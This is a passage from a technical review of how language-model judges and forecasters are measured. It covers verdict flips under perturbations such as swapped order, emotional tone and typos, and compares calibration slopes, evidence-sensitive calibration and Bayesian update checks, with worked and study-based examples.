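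A logistic regression that accounted for differences between cues, models and questions gave a similar result. Each additional 0.1 of confidence multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47, so the odds were about a twentieth as high for a verdict at 0.95 confidence as for one at 0.55.

The two excluded cues flipped even confident verdicts. Sending only uncertain cases to a human would therefore catch many flips caused by a swapped order or a claimed majority, but miss many caused by an angry tone in the better answer.

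A second model may not catch these errors either, because typed decision models and language models from 2026 tended to flip on the same prompts. The estimated effects of individual prompts on the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. For emotional tone, differences between prompts explained 90% of the variation in the language models' flips. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Human ratings of the rewritten answers could show whether the rewrites that flipped the most verdicts also made the answers less clear.

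Flip rates also don't count changes in probability that fail to cross the threshold. For emotional tone, swapped order, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as it flipped. These shifts matter if software uses the probability itself, for instance as a reward when training another model.

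### Typos and missing accents

Everyday spelling errors cause fewer flips than emotional rewriting does. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 3,360 French questions. The questions covered seven tasks, from rating product reviews to mathematics, and had between two and five possible answers. The researchers removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos, each at two intensities. At the higher intensity, typos or missing accents affected about 10% of words, and missing apostrophes affected about 5%. The researchers left numbers and answer options unchanged, and human reviewers checked a sample to make sure the questions kept their meaning.

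A flip here means that the model's most probable answer changed, including from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate was between 3.2% and 7.7% at the lower intensity. The table gives the results at the higher intensity, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | All flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9% | 3.4% | 1.6% | −1.8 |
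| Qwen3-14B | 4.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | −1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.7% | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | −0.6 |

Most of the instability does not show up in accuracy. Gemma-3-4B changed more than one answer in nine, but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because many flips in opposite directions cancelled out. Qwen3-14B lost the same amount of accuracy but flipped less than half as often. A change from wrong to right also counts as instability, because a missing accent is no reason for an answer to change.

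Sampling noise cannot explain these flips. Yu and colleagues calculated each option's probability from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling a reply.

Margins predicted flips well in the French test. For each model, the researchers ranked the questions it had originally answered correctly by margin, the difference in probability between its top two answers. The quarter with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the changes from right to wrong, depending on the model and intensity. It would have contained about 25% if margins had no bearing on flips.

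This pattern is much stronger than the one *Will the Judge Flip?* found for swapped answers, where the margin was a poor predictor of flips. One likely reason is that the spelling changes usually had small effects. They lowered the average probability of the correct answer by no more than 1.6 points, so most flips occurred where a small change in probability was enough to flip the verdict.

The kind of error also matters. At the higher intensity, keyboard typos reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and in every model they did more damage than missing apostrophes or accents. Running the text through a spelling checker recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points of average accuracy at that intensity, so spell-checking can prevent some harmful flips without any change to the model.

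### Changes that should reverse the verdict

Lukassen and colleagues' nonsense test used 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. In each pair, the better answer was altered so that its reasoning was broken but its final result was still right, a change that should flip the model's verdict. In one example, the altered solution to a problem about the price of a pen involved unicorn horns and a dragon's scale but still concluded that the pen cost one dollar.

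The typed decision models changed 88% to 99% of their verdicts, and the language models from 2026 changed 89% to 97%. GPT-4o changed 97%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo changed only 62%. After allowing for repeat noise, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to detect the nonsense in about 35 of every 100 pairs.

High rates on this test are weaker evidence of sound judgment than they seem, because the nonsense changed the style of the answer as well as its logic. The tone test shows that a change of style alone can flip many verdicts. Jev responded to the broken reasoning in 98% of pairs, but it also stopped choosing better answers when only their tone was made emotional. Some of its correct flips may have been caused by the change in style.

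A cleaner test would change one fact and keep the style the same. In the clinic example, the researcher could replace "March" with "June" in the minutes, which would reverse the correct verdict on the claim that the night service closed in March. A model that still approved the claim would have missed the evidence, and if the model changed its verdict, tone and length could not be the reason.

### The rates and their definitions

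The table puts the main results side by side. Rates given in points are excess rates, and all the others are raw percentages.

| Study | What changed | What counts as a flip | Models and items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Order of answers shuffled between runs, temperature 1 | A run departs from the majority verdict, with ties as a third outcome | 2 models, 29 comparisons, 50 runs | 13.3% and 13.9% |
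| Ayyagari | Nothing, temperature 0 | Two runs disagree, including a move to a tie | 4 models, 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons, 10 runs | 0.13% to 5.2% |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Nothing | Two runs choose different answers | 5 language models from 2026, 439 comparisons | 1.8% to 9.3% |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Order of answers swapped | The model chooses a different answer, not just a different label | 8 typed decision models and 5 language models from 2026, 439 comparisons | 8 to 24 points (typed), 1 to 6 points (language models) |
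| Lukassen and colleagues | Emotional tone in one answer | The model chooses a different answer | The same 13 models, 1,193 prompts from 150 comparisons | 24 to 39 points (typed), 29 to 38 points (language models) |
| Weng and colleagues | Safety policy reworded | Verdict differs from the majority of three runs with the original policy | 3 models; 582 usable pairs for Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 to 7.6 points |
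| Yu and colleagues | Typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes | Most probable answer changes, including between wrong answers | 6 models, 3,360 questions | 3.2% to 7.7% (lower intensity), 4.5% to 11.5% (higher) |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Better answer's reasoning replaced with nonsense | The model chooses a different answer, which is usually correct here | 8 typed decision models and 7 language models, 500 comparisons | 88% to 99% (typed), 62% to 97% (language models) |

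## Whether the probability moves as much as the evidence warrants

A verdict flips only when the stated probability crosses the decision threshold, so the flip rate doesn't measure how far the probability moved. In this constructed example, a model judges three claims before and after someone adds a page to the clinic's minutes, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Claim | Before | After | Change in log-odds | Verdict |
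|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | −2.74 | Stays |
| B | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.08 | Flips |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Stays |

The model's probability for claim A fell as if the page were strong evidence against it, about 15 times more likely to appear if the claim is false, but the verdict stayed the same. The verdict flipped on claim B, although the probability barely moved. A flip count also scores claim A the same as claim C, where the probability did not move at all. Large moves without a flip are common, as the results for typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study show.

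Comparing the probabilities themselves shows how far each one moved. To judge whether it moved too far or not far enough, an analyst also needs to know how far it should have moved.

### Comparing confidence with the chance of success

To test whether a model's confidence moves as much as the evidence warrants, Li and colleagues measure how often the model succeeds with different evidence. They use the term "evidence state" for a question together with the evidence shown. For each state, they sample ten answers from the model and use the share that are right to estimate its success probability, p*. In a separate prompt, the model must choose between "A" (answer now) and "S" (seek more information). They take the token probability of "A" relative to "S" as the model's confidence, c.

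Their standard, evidence-state calibration, has two conditions:

- **Calibration:** among all states with confidence c, the average success probability is c.
- **Evidence sensitivity:** between any two states of the same problem, confidence changes by as much as the success probability does.

They also split the mean squared error of the confidence into two parts:

mean of (c − p*)² = mean of (c̄ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)² + mean of [1/(2mᵢ²)] Σ δₛₜ²

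Here c̄ᵢ and p̄ᵢ are the average confidence and success probability over the mᵢ states of problem i. The gap δₛₜ is the change in confidence from state s to state t minus the change in success probability, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of states. Each problem's weight is proportional to its number of states. The between-problem part shows whether confidence is right on average for each problem, and the within-problem part shows whether it changes correctly with the evidence.

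In the opening example, the model diagnoses the patient with fatigue correctly 40% of the time from the history and 90% of the time with the tests. If its confidence is 65% in both states, the between-problem error is 0. The gap δ is −0.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, so the within-problem error is (0.25 + 0.25)/8 = 0.0625. A confidence of 90% in both states would raise the between-problem error to 0.0625 and leave the within-problem error unchanged. Any constant confidence gives the same within-problem error, which equals the variance of the success probability across the states.

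A model can be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence never responds to a change in evidence. Suppose the model's confidence at every state of a problem equals its average success probability on that problem. Then the average success probability among all states with confidence c is c, which satisfies the calibration condition.

A model can meet both conditions and still make errors that cancel between problems. Suppose the success probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 in one problem and 0.5 and 0.9 in another, and the model's confidence is 0.4 and 0.8 in both. The model meets both conditions, but its confidence is always 0.1 too high in the first problem and 0.1 too low in the second. The total squared error reveals such errors because it is 0 only if every confidence is right.

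Li and colleagues tested four models on two sets of clinical cases and on three-fact questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts from Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models to make their confidence match their measured success rates, a method they call SuffiCE. To measure how the models responded to added evidence, they correlated changes in confidence with changes in success rate. The table shows the results on MuSiQue. The Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate over ten answers.

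| Model | Brier: original | Brier: Platt scaling | Brier: SuffiCE | Change correlation: original | Change correlation: Platt scaling | Change correlation: SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

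SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% across all three datasets. Platt scaling alone achieved 66% to 84% of that improvement, but the correlation rose much less. A model's confidence can therefore become far more accurate on average while still responding poorly to evidence.

One MuSiQue question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Answering it requires three facts: the religion is Islam, the convert was Ali, and Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions of this type, when the model had the paragraphs for only the first two facts, its confidence before training averaged 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. Its confidence rose with the amount of evidence, even when the decisive fact was missing. SuffiCE lowered the average confidence with those two paragraphs to 0.16.

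A medical case shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 20% of its answers from the history alone, 40% with an X-ray and 100% once it also had the biopsy. Before training, its confidence was 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. The trained model's confidence was still too high without the biopsy, but it rose clearly when that decisive test was added.

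The training did not fully transfer between datasets. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on exam cases and tested it on hospital admissions, the change correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.32, but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The model succeeded on about 50% of the exam states and 81% of the hospital states, so its confidence after training was too low on the hospital admissions.

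This standard concerns the model's chance of answering correctly, which can change even when the probability of a claim should not. An older experiment in *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) illustrates the difference. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o three sets of questions with various kinds of evidence. True evidence raised average written confidence in all six combinations of model and question set, while irrelevant passages lowered it in five.

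Kim and colleagues count the drop in confidence as an error because irrelevant evidence should leave a probability unchanged. But on one set of trivia questions, the irrelevant passages reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 85% to 70%, and its confidence fell from 83% to 69%. The passages evidently distracted the model, so its lower confidence accurately estimated its chance of being right.

### Updates measured in decibans

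The Bayes factor of the evidence is the appropriate reference for how much the probability of a claim should move. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* measures updates in decibans, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. An update of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10. Moving from a probability of 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, which is an update of about 4.8 decibans.

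A typical hypothesis in the study is that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line. The model receives published results from related experiments one at a time and states a probability after each. Nobody knows the correct Bayes factor of each result, so the researchers checked the updates in groups. If a model's updates of +5 decibans are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be 5 decibans higher after such updates than after updates near 0 from a similar starting probability.

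The researchers plotted the actual difference in odds against the size of the updates and fitted a line through the origin. The line's slope, β, is 1 if the updates are the right size on average, below 1 if the model overreacts, and above 1 if it underreacts.

Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a β below 1. The values ranged from 0.13 for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning to 0.89 for a version of it that the researchers trained with a reward based on the Brier score. Only the trained version's interval included 1. At a β of 0.13, a model that moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.91 should, on average, have moved it only to 0.57.

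Another trained version, a classifier that returns a probability without writing text, had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820) in the study, but its updates were still the wrong size (β = 0.41).

Part of the measured overreaction may be due to random variation. The test used only one sample of each written probability, and noise in the updates pulls β toward 0. Random variation cannot explain the classifier's β, because the classifier always returns the same probability for the same input.

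The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly 0, which made up 68% of the updates from the model with a β of 0.89 and 1% of the classifier's. The 0.89 therefore covers only the 32% of cases in which the model's probability changed, and does not measure whether it should have changed in the rest.

A model's probability can move too far after each result and still change little overall, because large updates in opposite directions cancel. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.4 decibans toward the truth, which would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.58. The untrained Qwen model had moved an average of 4.4 decibans, enough to raise it to 0.73. Both models' probabilities were also too low on average, which is a separate problem from updating by the wrong amount.

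### A check that needs no outcomes

If a forecaster repeatedly raises a probability and then lowers it again, that is a sign of overreaction, whatever the outcome. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test based on this idea.

The test relies on a property of coherent forecasts: the current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the next piece of evidence could produce. A forecaster who expects to be at 0.8 tomorrow, on average, should already be at 0.8 today. If p is the current probability, p′ is the next one and E is the expected value, then

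E[(p′ − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The left side is the expected squared movement in the probability. The right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. Both sides equal E[p′²] − p² because E[p′] = p.

In a constructed example, a claim about the clinic starts with a probability of 0.5. Each passage of the minutes favours the claim with probability 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false, independently of the other passages. A favourable passage therefore triples the odds that the claim is true, and an unfavourable one divides them by 3.

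The first passage moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, each with a 50% chance. The squared movement is 0.25² = 0.0625 either way, and p(1 − p) falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875.

If the probability is 0.75 after the first passage, the second has a 62.5% chance of raising it to 0.9 and a 37.5% chance of returning it to 0.5. The expected squared movement is 0.625 × 0.15² + 0.375 × 0.25² = 0.0375. Expected uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.1875 to 0.625 × 0.09 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.15. By symmetry, the results are the same starting from 0.25.

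The table compares this forecaster with three others that read the same two passages.

| Forecaster | Odds multiplied or divided by | Expected squared movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Overreacts | 9 | 0.225 | 0.149 |
| Underreacts | 1.73 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Never moves | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overreaction produces more movement than the fall in uncertainty justifies, and underreaction produces less. The test can show that a model's probabilities are incoherent, but a forecaster that ignores all evidence passes it, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 0. Passing therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are informative. Repeat noise is also a problem, because random changes between runs add movement without reducing uncertainty.

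Favourable and unfavourable passages must also be as common in the test as they would be in practice. If a tester selects two favourable passages, the correct forecaster moves from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. Its squared movement is 0.085 and its fall in uncertainty is 0.16, so it appears to underreact. If the tester follows a favourable passage with an unfavourable one, the correct forecaster returns to 0.5 after a squared movement of 0.125 and no fall in uncertainty, so it appears to overreact. The biology benchmark deliberately balances cases with plentiful and scarce evidence, so even a correct forecaster might fail this test on it.

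### Evidence ladders and the update slope

How testers choose evidence also affects simpler measures of movement. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models 40 questions with known answers from the prediction market Manifold. They asked each question at four levels of an evidence ladder: no context, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and further facts with analysis. For events that did not happen, they replaced each forecast p with 1 − p, so a higher number always means a forecast closer to the truth. The update slope is the coefficient in a linear regression of this number on the level of the ladder.

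The update slope describes how the forecast for one question changes as evidence accumulates, whereas the calibration slope compares stated probabilities with outcomes over many claims. The update slope has no ideal value, because the right amount of movement depends on how informative each level of evidence is. A model that overreacts to evidence for the correct answer gets a steeper slope than one that responds correctly.

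The update slope also has a ceiling that depends on the first forecast. If a₀ to a₃ are the four forecasts after the replacement, the slope is

(−1.5a₀ − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 1.5a₃)/5

If the forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope is largest when a₁ equals a₀ and the last two forecasts are both 1, which gives 0.4 × (1 − a₀). The largest possible slope is 0.2 for a model that starts at 0.5 and 0.04 for one that starts at 0.9, so ranking models by update slope penalises those that begin with accurate forecasts.

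A language model wrote two versions of the ladders. For one, it was given each question's outcome and told not to reveal it. For the other, it was not given the outcome. The seven models' average probability started at about 0.52 in both versions. By the top level, it had risen to 0.687 with the ladders written with the outcome and 0.566 with those written without it. The average update slope was about four times as large when the writer had the outcome (0.065 compared with 0.017).

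An audit found explicit hints of the outcome at a rate of only 1.67%. The informed builder may have selected and strengthened facts that pointed to the right answer without stating it. Alternatively, the blind builder may have written weaker ladders because the decisive facts emerged just before the question closed. Jenkins and Cardei cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the slope depends heavily on which builder wrote the ladder. The builder also affected the ranking. GPT-5 mini had the steepest slope of the seven with informed ladders but the fifth steepest with blind ones.

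In a regression on the blind data, movement toward the truth by the third of the four levels predicted a lower Brier score at the fourth. The coefficient strengthened from −0.51 to −1.66 when the regression controlled for the starting point, measured by the Brier score with no context. This may be partly because a forecast that is already close to the truth at the third level will usually still be close at the fourth.

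### Direction, hearsay and answers at the ends of the scale

An analyst can check the direction of an update even when nobody knows its right size. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) does this with everyday scenes based on photo captions. Each scene has a hypothesis, a sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

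Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way, on 120 or 240 scenes. In separate requests, the models gave a probability without the extra sentence, with its strengthening version, and with its weakening version. Jhang counted movement in the expected direction as positive and averaged the two changes. This average is half the difference between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one, so the starting probability doesn't affect it. All 15 configurations had positive averages across scenes, from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points.

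Jhang then changed the words introducing the sentence from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". This reduced the average movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The effect was not clear in gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B.

Some discount is reasonable when evidence comes from a person, who may be mistaken. If a fact triples the odds of a hypothesis, hearing it from an unknown speaker might only double them. But in the seven configurations that Jhang ran locally or through command-line programs, the new introduction also made movement in the wrong direction more common. An ordinary discount for unreliability would shrink a change, not reverse it. The data cannot show whether the average discount was the right size, because the human labels give only the direction of each change.

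Probabilities near 0% or 100% can hide a response to evidence. A model that starts at 100% cannot go higher after a strengthening sentence, and one that starts at 98% can rise by only two percentage points.

Jhang tried to reduce extreme answers by asking for five estimates with weights and taking their weighted average. The share of probabilities at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points across the 15 configurations. But the change in average movement ranged from a drop of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5. A method that moves probabilities away from 0% and 100% can therefore make them less responsive to evidence.

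### Adding noise to the input

If a model relies on its input, corrupting that input should make its judgments less accurate. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) turned this into a test to run before using a model as a judge. They increased the input noise in steps, ran GPT-5 mini five times at each step, and fitted a straight line to its performance. The model passed if the line sloped downward significantly.

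They added random amounts to the numbers in data tables, and performance fell significantly in 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. They also deleted words from text and added typos, and accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model relied on shortcuts or memorised associations for many of the tables. They also found that GPT-5 mini tended to be less accurate, even with clean data, on the tasks where noise had no significant effect. This supports their view that failing the test is a warning sign. But noise can't lower a model's accuracy much if the model is already close to guessing, so a flat line does not establish the cause.

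The test measures accuracy, not stated probabilities. A model could pass by making more mistakes as noise increases, even if it gave every answer a confidence of 95%. To test the probabilities, an analyst would also need to check whether confidence falls with accuracy.

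## Cases where the three measures disagree

A model can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. The reasons are clearest in constructed cases, where the cause of each disagreement is built in. Measured cases are harder to interpret, but several show the same patterns.

### Calibrated but unstable

Suppose the clinic's minutes contain two clues to whether a claim is true, one in the staff rota and one in the budget. Each clue is right 75% of the time, independently of the other, and half of all claims are true. One wording of the question leads the model to rely on the rota and ignore the budget, and another wording does the reverse. With either wording, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.75 if the clue it relies on favours the claim and 0.25 if it does not.

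The table shows what happens with 320 claims.

| Clues | Claims | True claims | Share true | Average of the two stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour the claim | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.75 |
| They conflict | 120 | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both count against it | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.25 |

With the first wording, the model gives 160 claims a probability of 0.75, and 120 of them are true. It gives the other 160 a probability of 0.25, and 40 are true. The slope is therefore 1, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy of 75%. The same is true of the second wording. But the verdict changes on all 120 claims with conflicting clues, so the flip rate is 37.5%. Half of these flips go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so accuracy doesn't reveal them either.

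These flips are unwarranted because rewording the question adds no evidence. A model that used both clues would give the same verdict with either wording. The high flip rate therefore shows that the model ignores evidence it already has, which neither the slope nor overconfidence can show.

Averaging the two forecasts removes the dependence on wording but makes the probabilities too close to 0.5. When both forecasts are 0.75, their average is also 0.75, but 90% of those claims are true. The average has log-odds of 1.10, while the two clues together justify 2.20, so the average has a calibration slope of 2. Its Brier score is 0.164, compared with 0.188 for a single wording, and doubling its log-odds lowers the score to 0.150.

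Combined forecasts often need sharpening, and one reason is that each forecaster is suitably cautious given what they know, but the group knows more than any one member. Jonathan Baron and colleagues described this in a 2014 paper, which Alur and colleagues cite for the correction in their forecasting system.

The right amount of sharpening depends on how much the forecasts overlap. If both wordings led the model to the rota, the verdict would never flip, 0.75 would be the correct average, and doubling its log-odds would make it too extreme.

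### Stable but overconfident

A second model always states a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 75% of the time at each value. It gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, so its flip rate is 0. But its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 24 percentage points, and its calibration slope is ln 3 / ln 99 = 0.24.

Overconfidence can also prevent flips that should happen. The earlier remark, which halves the odds of a claim, should lower a correct probability of 0.60 (odds of 1.5) to 0.43 (odds of 0.75) and change the verdict from "true" to "false". A model that doubles the correct log-odds starts at 0.69 (odds of 2.25) instead. If it then halves its odds as it should, its probability falls only to 0.53 (odds of 1.125), and its verdict stays at "true".

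This happens only because the model inflates its starting probability but not its update. If it also doubled the remark's effect on the log-odds, its odds would fall by a factor of four, to 0.56, which is a probability of 0.36, and the verdict would flip at the right point. These two models give identical original probabilities, so an analyst has to add evidence and see how the verdicts respond to tell them apart.

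Average overconfidence can also be 0 when the probabilities are too extreme. In the earlier example, underconfidence in the verdicts given with confidence 0.6 cancelled overconfidence in those given with confidence 0.9, but the slope was below 1 under both ways of coding the outcome.

### A forecast that never changes

A model that assigns every claim the base rate, such as 0.6 when 60% of the claims are true, has no overconfidence, no verdict flips and no estimable slope. An analyst who saw only the first two results might rate the model highly, even though it gives true and false claims the same probability.

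Xia and colleagues simulated a forecaster like this, which always stated 0.5, the overall success rate. It had an ECE of 0.00 and a perfect score for stability across equivalent answers. The problem showed only in its AUROC of 0.50 and its sensitivity of 0.

The simulation also shows that sensitivity can come from noise. Another forecaster ignored the answer and stated 0 or 1 at random, choosing 1 more often for easier questions. It had a sensitivity of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.67, but its ECE was 0.33 and its stability score only 0.72. A model's confidence must therefore change in the right cases, so evidence-state calibration compares each change in confidence with the change in the model's success rate.

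### Why rescaling does not change the flips

Multiplying the log-odds by a positive constant k can correct the slope, but it leaves every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. The verdict is "true" if the log-odds L are above 0, and

kL > 0 exactly when L > 0

Multiplying a model's log-odds by a positive constant k doesn't change its verdict on either version of an input, so the flip rate, the repeat flip rate and the excess all stay the same. The slope, however, is divided by k. For example, multiplying the stable model's log-odds by 0.24 turns 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.01 into 0.25. Its slope becomes 1 and its overconfidence disappears, but its flip rate is still 0.

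The same is true of questions with more than two options, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the options' probabilities. Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on French questions without typos or missing accents, and found that it also improved the probabilities on questions with these errors. Combining temperature scaling with automatic spelling repair, which can change a model's answers, gave better Brier scores than either method alone.

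An intercept or a different threshold breaks this invariance. If the correction is a + bL with a positive b, and the decision threshold is t, the verdict is "true" when

L > (logit(t) − a)/b

The correction therefore moves the cut-off on the model's original scale, unless the user adjusts the threshold to compensate. If b is 0.5, a is 0 and the clinic's threshold t is 0.9, the cut-off moves from 0.9 to 0.988.

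| Stated probability before and after rewording | Flips without correction? | Corrected probabilities | Flips with correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | Yes | 0.81 and 0.70 | No |
| 0.995 and 0.97 | No | 0.93 and 0.85 | Yes |

The flip rate can rise or fall, depending on how many claims are near each cut-off. An analyst who fits an intercept, or whose users apply a threshold other than 0.5, should therefore remeasure the flip rate on the corrected probabilities.

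Shrinking a model's log-odds toward 0 usually reduces the spread of its probabilities across wordings without preventing any verdict flips. Measures of that spread can therefore make the model seem more robust.

### Two kinds of noise

Verdicts can vary from run to run for two reasons, and only one of them affects calibration.

In the first case, the model reaches a correct belief, but random error distorts the probability it states. The error pushes some stated probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so the slope falls below 1 and some verdicts flip. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that such random error can make judges appear overconfident even if their underlying beliefs are unbiased.

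In the second case, the model uses only part of the evidence in each run and gives the correct probability given that part. Verdicts still flip, as they did with the rota and the budget, but the calibration slope for single runs is 1.

Alur and colleagues attribute the differences between runs of their system to missed information, fixation on a wrong base rate, and the randomness of language models. Missing information leaves a run with partial evidence, while the other two causes are errors.

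Averaging several runs and refitting the slope helps separate the two. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and both evidence and error are normally distributed on the log-odds scale. If a model correctly uses evidence of strength C, the evidence raises the average log-odds of true claims by C/2, lowers the average for false claims by C/2, and adds a variance of C within each group.

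Let C be the strength of the evidence that every run uses, U the strength of the evidence that is specific to one run, and E the variance of the random error. When an analyst averages the log-odds of m runs, the means for true and false claims stay at ±(C + U)/2, while the variance within each group falls to C + (U + E)/m. For two normal distributions with opposite means and the same variance, the calibration slope is the distance between the means divided by that variance:

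slope = (C + U) / (C + (U + E)/m)

With random error alone, the slope rises toward 1 as m grows but never passes it. With partial evidence, the slope starts at 1 and rises above it. The table gives three constructed cases.

| Source of variation | Values of C, U, E | Two runs disagree | Slope, 1 run | Slope, mean of 2 | Slope, mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 2, 0, 2 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
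| Partial evidence | 1, 1, 0 | 25% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Both | 1, 1, 2 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.54 |

The first two models have similar flip rates, but only one has single forecasts that need to be pulled toward 0.5. The third model's single forecasts are too extreme, but the average of ten of them is too cautious. A multiplier chosen for the average would therefore make the model's single forecasts worse, as may have happened with √3 and GPT-5.1.

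A model that deliberately hedges can look like the second model if the analyst examines only averages. The slope for single runs distinguishes them, because it is already above 1 for a model that hedges on every run. The test needs outcomes for at least a few hundred claims and cannot detect an error that the model repeats on every run, because averaging doesn't remove it.

When runs disagree, looking for the missing evidence may work better than adjusting the average. Alur and colleagues first had a language model read all the forecasts and produce a single forecast, but the result was less accurate than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervisor model therefore looks up the disputed facts instead.

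### A steady model whose probabilities are too high

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, provide a real case in which the measures disagree. They asked language models for the probability that a student at Huangshan University in China would score at least 53 on the Self-Rating Depression Scale, the cut-off for a positive screen, which is not a diagnosis of depression. The models saw each student's sex, age and results on other questionnaires, including one about anxiety, but not the answers to the depression scale.

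The researchers tested three models with four prompts each on 2,186 second-year students, 24.4% of whom reached the cut-off. They chose the two best combinations, mainly for the quality of their verdicts, and tested them on 2,258 third-year students, 27.9% of whom reached the cut-off. The two combinations were GPT-5.4-mini with two worked examples in the prompt and Gemini 3 Flash with four.

| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
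|---|---|---|
| Slope, second-years | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Intercept, second-years | −0.95 | −1.21 |
| Slope, third-years | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Intercept, third-years | −0.71 | −0.93 |
| AUROC, third-years | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| ECE, third-years | 0.113 | 0.151 |
| Brier score, third-years | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| Third-years whose verdict ever changed in ten runs | 23.6% | 1.5% |

Gemini has the better slope, ranks students slightly better and hardly ever changes its verdict. But its ECE and Brier score are worse, because its probabilities are too high. Among the second-years, when Gemini states a probability of 0.5, the actual probability is about 0.23 (log-odds of −1.21), and when it states 0.8, the actual probability is about 0.56.

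The worked examples cannot be the main cause, although half of them were positive and a model might infer that half of all students are. Among the second-years, Gemini's ECE was 0.35 to 0.36 with the two prompts that had no examples and 0.19 with four examples. The study's logistic regression has a similar pattern, with a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −1.39, and its cause is clearer. The researchers fitted it with weights that made positive and negative cases count equally, which raises the predicted probability of the rarer outcome.

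Verdicts can be useful even when the probabilities behind them are far too high. A threshold of 0.5 on Gemini's scale corresponds to about 0.23 on the corrected scale, which would be right if missing a positive case were about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Many screening programmes might accept that trade-off. The high probabilities become a problem if a counsellor reads the stated 0.5 as an even chance, or if software compares it with a threshold chosen for calibrated probabilities. The ranking can still be useful, as with the forecasts for open conjectures.

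The 23.6% figure counts every student whose verdict changed at least once in ten runs, so it is higher than the repeat flip rate between two runs. The study also reports that, on average, about 6% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs differed from the student's majority verdict, which puts the repeat flip rate between roughly 6% and 12%. For Gemini, about 0.25% of runs did. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 instead of 0.1 made no clear difference to GPT-5.4-mini in a sample of 400 students.

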